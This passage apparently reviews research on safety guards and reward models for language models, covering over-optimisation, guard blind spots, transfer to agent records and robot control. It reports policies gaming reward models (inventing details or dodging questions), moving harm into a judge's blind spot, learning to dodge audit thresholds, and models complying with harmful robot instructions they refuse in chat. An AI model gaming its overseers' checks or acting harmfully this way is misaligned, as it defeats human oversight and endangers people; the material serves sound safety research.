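TS-Flow adds the guard's analysis to the text that the agent reads before it tries again. If an agent were trained this way and rewarded only for the final result, it might learn to propose anything and rely on the guard to correct it, as a robot might when its actions are filtered. Penalizing each warning would discourage this, as it did for robots, but it would also strengthen the selection effect, because the agent would gain by finding harmful calls that the guard misses. On AgentDojo, TS-Guard missed about one unsafe call in ten.

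## How language safety models perform under optimisation and on unfamiliar inputs

TS-Guard missed about one unsafe call in ten on a fixed set of recorded steps. A guard can do worse in use for two reasons. Its inputs may come from a new source, such as different users, or an agent's logs instead of a chat. Or a policy may be training against the guard's scores, which then affect the outputs the guard has to judge next. Good results on new sources are weak evidence of how a guard will perform during training, because the selection effect pushes the policy towards the guard's mistakes.

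### Scores that stop tracking quality

Researchers first studied optimisation against a learned score using reward models for helpfulness. They call the failure over-optimisation, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) distinguishes from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones, whereas an over-optimised policy earns higher scores that no longer reflect what people want. Testing the policy on new prompts won't expose this if the model that scored it in training also scores the test answers, as in the HC-RLHF experiments of Chittepu and colleagues.

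In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how the true quality of a policy's answers diverges from their score as the policy is optimised against an imperfect reward model. To measure true quality, they replaced the human annotators with a fixed "gold" reward model, which the imperfect model approximated. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold score first rose roughly with the square root of the policy's distance from its starting point and then declined. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the gold score also rose and then declined without any training, when they selected the highest-scoring of many sampled answers.

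In 2023, Moskovitz and colleagues proposed a remedy for over-optimisation that borrows from constrained reinforcement learning. They estimated the score beyond which each reward model stops being useful, and used Lagrange multipliers to keep training from pushing past it. Estimating that score requires some true judgments of quality. Another remedy is to retrain the reward model on fresh human feedback, as Safe RLHF does with its cost model in every round. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining slows over-optimisation but helps less each time.

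### Equal accuracy, opposite mistakes

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, repeated the gold-model experiment with small language models from the Qwen and Llama families. They trained one reward model from each family and matched the two for accuracy, so that both agreed with the gold score on 79.8% of held-out comparisons. Then they trained policies from both families against each reward model for 600 steps and calculated how much of the gain was empty:

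$$1-\frac{\text{rise in the gold score}}{\text{rise in the reward model's score}}.$$

By the end of training, 41% to 66% of the rise in the reward model's score was not matched by a rise in the gold score, with both measured in standard deviations. The gold score levelled off and fell at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the penalty that keeps a policy close to its starting point.

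The two reward models produced policies that behaved very differently. Wang and colleagues asked the policies about studies, laws and companies that don't exist, and separately asked them ordinary factual questions.

| | Before training | After training on the Qwen reward model | After training on the Llama reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen policy: invented details | 83% | 97% | 17% |
| Qwen policy: left factual questions unanswered | 10% | 10% | 67% |
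| Llama policy: invented details | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Llama policy: left factual questions unanswered | 21% | 10% | 98% |

Neither reward model checks facts. The Qwen model gives higher scores to answers that state specifics confidently, and the Llama model to answers that appear diligent, such as those that explain how to look the answer up. The two models were equally accurate, and their accuracy did not reveal these biases. A developer who picks a safety model by its held-out accuracy may therefore learn little about how a policy will exploit it.

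Behaviour that a reward model overlooks doesn't always become more common during training, though. Neither reward model penalised or favoured answers that adopted a user's wrong suggestion, and the frequency of these answers hardly changed. This fits the selection effect, which occurs only when the overlooked behaviour earns reward.

Wang and colleagues also tested audits, which replaced the reward model's score with the gold score on some answers and penalised large discrepancies between the two. With the expected penalty held constant, raising the audit rate from 2% to 20% added about 4 percentage points to the share of answers that a separate judge preferred. They also tried auditing only answers on which the two reward models disagreed by more than a set amount. A small excess of answers then appeared just below that threshold, an early sign that policies can learn to avoid triggering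 a predictable rule.

### Harm in a safety judge's blind spot

These experiments measured general quality, while *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on harm. Jev is a commercial model that returns the probability $p$ that a response is harmful. It can also work as a cheap first gate that decides clear cases and sends doubtful ones to a stronger judge. Lee and colleagues counted a verdict as clear if its probability, according to Jev, was at least 0.93. The blind spot consists of harmful responses that Jev clearly passes, which therefore never reach the stronger judge.

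Of 267 responses that people had labelled harmful, Jev clearly passed 30 (11%) as safe. It never clearly flagged a harmless response as harmful. The open guard models Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard missed harmful responses at about the same rate, and each missed about half of the 30 that Jev passed. If Llama Guard 3's errors were independent of Jev's, it would have missed only about 3 of them. A second guard therefore adds less protection than its own accuracy suggests. Raising the threshold to 0.99 cut the share of harmful responses that Jev clearly passed to 1.9%, but the stronger judge then had to decide 63% of all cases.

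Lee and colleagues next trained two open models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using $1-p$ as the reward on harmful requests. They tracked both the amount of harm in the blind spot and its share of all remaining harm, which can move in opposite directions. Suppose a policy starts with 100 harmful answers per 1,000, and 10 of them are in the blind spot because the judge clearly passes them. If training leaves 20 harmful answers and the judge clearly passes 6, the amount has fallen from 10 to 6 while the share has tripled from 10% to 30%. If the judge clearly passes 15 of the 20, the amount has risen from 10 to 15, so the policy has moved harm into the blind spot. They call this escape.

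| Reward | Runs | Change in the amount of passed harm |
|---|---|---|
| Jev's probability | 11 | Fell in all 11, clearly in 7 |
| Jev's verdict as 1 or 0 | 2 | Rose clearly in both |
| WildGuard's probability | 2 | Rose clearly in 1, according to one of two reference judges |

Optimisation against the judge made the policies safer overall, but the judge missed much of the harm that remained. In most of the 11 runs, the amount of harm fell while the share the judge missed rose. On a standard test of harmful requests, one version of the training cut the success rate of attacks on the Llama model from 28.7% to at most 3.3%. The yes-or-no reward did worse, possibly because it treats a response scored 0.49 the same as one scored 0.01, but the evidence is limited to two runs on one model.

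The measured amounts of passed harm depend on reference judges that are themselves language models. The main one, Qwen3Guard, probably overstated the level, because people who checked a sample from the end of training found only 13.3% of the flagged passes harmful. Harm that both Jev and the reference judge miss would not be counted. Of the 10 clear passes in the sample that people labelled harmful, the stronger judge meant to back up Jev caught none, and frontier models caught at most one.

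### Checking a cost model against people

In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) compared cost models' scores with human verdicts. They claim that Safe RLHF's cost model bases its scores on alarming words rather than on what a response means. In one of their examples, the model gave an unsafe score to a refusal that contained the words "dangerous" and "unethical".

Their own cost model learns from safe and unsafe labels, without comparisons. They trained it on 2,500 labelled examples, most written or collected for the purpose, and tested both cost models on 1,000 prompts from the same collection. Policies trained with each method answered the prompts, both cost models scored the answers, and human experts reviewed them.

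| Answers from | Cost model | Passed as safe, out of 1,000 | Of these, unsafe according to experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF policy | New | 786 | 72 (9.2%) |
| Safe RLHF policy | Safe RLHF's | 94 | 8 (8.5%) |
| New policy | New | 898 | 56 (6.2%) |
| New policy | Safe RLHF's | 230 | 13 (5.7%) |

Pandit and colleagues describe their method as about eight times more efficient at identifying unsafe responses, but that figure compares the number of answers each model passed as safe, 786 for the new model and 94 for the older one. The last column shows that a pass from either model was about equally reliable. The older model was too conservative and blocked at least 628 of the Safe RLHF policy's safe answers. As a gate, it would have let through fewer harmful answers than the new model (8 against 72) but made the policy nearly useless.

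A test on the new model's own data favours it, so Pandit and colleagues also retrained it on Safe RLHF's training data and tested it and the older model on 1,000 Safe RLHF examples. The older model flagged all 534 unsafe responses, but also 422 of the 466 safe ones. The new model missed 8 unsafe responses and flagged 22 safe ones.

That comparison is fairer, and it confirms that the older model was far too strict as Pandit and colleagues ran it. It doesn't establish that keywords were the cause, because a model whose scores are all shifted upwards would produce the same pattern, and a different cut-off would fix it. Dai and colleagues reported accuracies of 85% to 96% for their cost models, against 58% here, so Pandit and colleagues may also have used a different version of the model or read its score differently. They also used XSTest, which includes 250 harmless prompts with alarming words.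 The older model accepted 18 of the Safe RLHF policy's answers to these prompts, while people accepted 221, but a model that flags nearly everything would also fail this test.

Pandit and colleagues offer a second explanation, that comparisons can outweigh the safety labels. Suppose annotators always rank a safe response as slightly more harmful than an even safer one that scores −0.9. Each comparison pushes the first response's score up and each label pushes it down. In their example, five responses give ten comparisons and five labels, and the score settles at about 0.1, on the unsafe side of zero. But in the loss that Dai and colleagues give, every comparison includes the safety labels of both responses, so a response gets one label for each comparison. The same calculation then gives −0.45, which is still safe, so the example doesn't explain the older model's strictness.

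"Certifiable" refers to a theorem about the policy's training. Pandit and colleagues replace the Lagrange multiplier with a fixed penalty weight that applies only while the average cost is above the limit. They prove that a large enough weight keeps the best policy's average cost within a chosen distance of the limit. As with HC-RLHF, the guarantee is about the cost model's average score, so the cost model's errors carry over to it.

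Human reviewers also judged policies trained with each combination of cost model and penalty. They found 64.0% of answers safe with Safe RLHF's method, 75.3% with only the cost model replaced, 70.3% with only the penalty replaced, and 93.6% with both replaced. This is useful evidence about optimisation because people, rather than the cost model, judged the optimised policies. The table above agrees with these results. The new cost model passed 72 unsafe answers per 1,000 from a policy trained against another model and 56 per 1,000 from the policy trained against the new model, so the amount of passed harm didn't grow under optimisation. The counts leave out harmful answers that the model blocked, so it is unknown whether the share of harmful answers it passed grew.

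### Guards on prompts from another source

Training a guard on one collection of prompts and testing it on another is a simple way to measure how well it handles a new source. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) tested ARBITER, a guard with 8 billion parameters, this way in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*. Before classifying a prompt, ARBITER writes the best case for a harmless reading and the best case for a harmful one, then compares them. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful prompts that the guard catches with the share of its warnings that are correct, with 100 being a perfect score.

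| Trained on | Tested on AEGIS 2.0 | Tested on WildGuardMix | Tested on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS 2.0 | **87.2** | 84.2 | 71.8 |
| WildGuardMix | 81.9 | **89.1** | 68.0 |
| ToxicChat | 78.9 | 73.4 | **82.3** |

The bold figures are for tests from the same source as the training data. Within each column, where the test is the same, ARBITER scored 5 to 16 points lower when it was trained on data from a different source. In five of six such transfers, it still did better than the other guards trained on the same data. The fall can be larger. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten guards and found that the best one's accuracy dropped from 91.0% on public prompts to 33.8% on 145 new ones, which were nearly all harmful and may also have been harder.

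### From chat to agent records

Those inputs were all prompts, but a training run with tools produces records of an agent's actions. A guard that works on chat can fail almost completely on these records. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested several guards on chat prompts, agent records, and cases where the guard has to apply a written policy.

| Guard | Chat prompts (four tests) | Agent records | Written policies |
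|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 75–85 | 9.8 | 4.3 |
| AgentDoG, built for agent records | – | 71.1 | 60.6 |
| PolicyGuard, built for written policies | – | 7.1 | 87.6 |
| UniGuard | 75–86 | 66.4 | 64.8 |

A larger Qwen3Guard, with 4 billion parameters, had an F1 score of 8.3 on agent records, so size wasn't the problem. UniGuard is the small Qwen3Guard after further training on 1,000 safety cases, each presented in several forms, such as a prompt, a conversation and an agent record. One part of the training makes the guard's internal representations of a case more similar across these forms. Without that part, UniGuard's F1 score on agent records was 42.6.

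The F1 improvement from 9.8 to 66.4 is large, but F1 can make a guard look better than it is. If half the records in a test are harmful, a guard that flags every record scores 67. The gain in calibration is easier to interpret. On agent records, the original guard's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 49 points, compared with 4 to 8 points on chat prompts. Its confidence scores on agent records would have been almost useless to a gate like Jev's, which forwards only doubtful cases. UniGuard reduced the gap on these records to 8 points.

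Pham and colleagues tested new formats and new policies but do not claim robustness to new tools or new kinds of harm. Their training records are also synthetic, so they may be tidier than the logs of a real training run.

### Why safe behaviour may transfer badly to new tasks

A policy can also fail on a new task because it never learned to do it safely. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* that more training on the old tasks won't fully solve this, because safe behaviour depends on the task in a more complicated way than merely effective behaviour does.

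The theory concerns a simple system whose next state is a linear function of its current state, the control applied and a disturbance. The task specifies which deviations matter most. Each task has one controller that is best without planning for the worst disturbance, and another that performs best when the worst disturbance occurs. Their Lipschitz constants $L$ measure how sharply each controller changes when the task changes a little. If $L$ is large, similar tasks can require very different controllers, and examples from one task help little with the next.

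Slutzky and colleagues proved, under several technical conditions, that

$$L_{\text{safe}}\ \ge\ \frac{\alpha^3}{\|A\|\,\big(2+4\|B\|^2\|R^{-1}\|\big)}\;L_{\text{unsafe}}.$$

Here $\|A\|$ is the largest factor by which the current state carries over to the next step, $\|B\|$ is the strength of the controls, and $R$ sets the penalty for using them. The factor $\alpha$ is at most 1 and depends on how these quantities align. If $\alpha$, $\|B\|$ and $\|R^{-1}\|$ are all 1, the fraction is $1/(6\|A\|)$. For a system that settles very quickly, with $\|A\|=0.01$, the safe controller's constant is at least about 17 times as large. With $\|A\|=0.25$ the fraction is 0.67, and the theorem no longer shows that safety is harder. In numerical tests, the safe controller's constant was consistently larger, even where the theorem did not guarantee this.

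Three experiments then compared learners that imitated a safe teacher with learners that imitated a teacher that ignored safety.

- **Linear control:** the system from the theory, with ten state variables.
- **Quadcopter:** a neural network flew a simulated quadcopter to different targets. One safe teacher avoided forbidden regions, and another was prepared for the worst gusts.
- **Language agent:** a Llama model with 1 billion parameters learned to handle customer records from GPT-5.2. The safe teacher had instructions such as notifying the user before saving personal information.

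The table gives the average difference between the learner's output and its teacher's. The units differ between experiments.

| Experiment | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear control | Safe | 2.2 | 4,018 |
| Linear control | Ignores safety | 1.4 | 34 |
| Quadcopter | Safe, avoids regions | 0.6 | 145 |
| Quadcopter | Safe, handles gusts | 0.7 | 194 |
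| Quadcopter | Ignores safety | 0.3 | 25 |
| Language agent | Safe | 16.5 | 25.9 |
| Language agent | Ignores safety | 15.8 | 16.9 |

Both kinds of teacher were about equally easy to copy on familiar tasks. On new tasks, imitation errors were much larger with a safe teacher. The effect was smallest for the language agent, whose error rose by 57% with the safe teacher and 7% with the other. These errors don't measure how often a quadcopter entered a forbidden region. All the learners were trained by imitation, so reinforcement learning might give a different result.

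The study concerns policies, but it suggests when a separate gate might help. In the quadcopter experiment, the forbidden regions were the same for every target. The policy needed a new safe route for each target, but the task of a gate that only had to recognise those regions would not have changed. That advantage disappears if the safety rule changes with the task, or if the gate is a safety critic whose estimates depend on what the policy will do next.

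### Refusing in chat and complying with a robot arm

In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) kept the model and the request fixed and changed only how the model could act. They gave seven frontier models five harmful instructions for a two-armed robot. One was to put a can of compressed air on a burner. The table gives the share of requests the models refused when the robot was simulated.

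| What the model does | Refused |
|---|---|
| Gives a user written instructions | 73% |
| Writes a plan, having learned that it controls a robot | 84% |
| Writes a program for the robot | 25% |
| Watches through cameras and moves the grippers | 19% |
| The same, with a list of the objects | 18% |
| Watches through cameras and sets the joint angles | 19% |

Results on a real robot were similar, with six models refusing in 18% of the 612 trials in which they moved the grippers. One model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had refused every request in text but refused none on the robot. Each task had only one wording, and a language model labelled the simulated trials. The models may also have refused more often because the trials looked like tests, so refusals could be even rarer in normal use.

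The list of objects made no difference, so a lack of information doesn't explain the drop. With the same list, the models refused the burner request in 51 of 70 written plans but in none of the simulated trials with the grippers. In the 174 burner runs where a model complied on the real robot, it never mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability, although the same models cite these dangers in text. The models also seemed to look for danger mainly at the start, since only 12 of 214 refusals on the real robot came partway through a task.

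These are again failures of the policy, and Sun and colleagues didn't test a gate. Still, a guard built from a chat model could have the same weakness, as Qwen3Guard's score on agent records suggests, so a developer should test it on the actions it will judge. The findings also suggest that a second model could serve as a gate by reading a written description of each proposed action and judging whether it is dangerous. This might draw on knowledge that the acting model doesn't use, but it would fail when the description is wrong. In another of the five tasks, two of the models mistook a baby doll for a bag, and a gate that relied on their descriptions would have approved the action as handling a bag.
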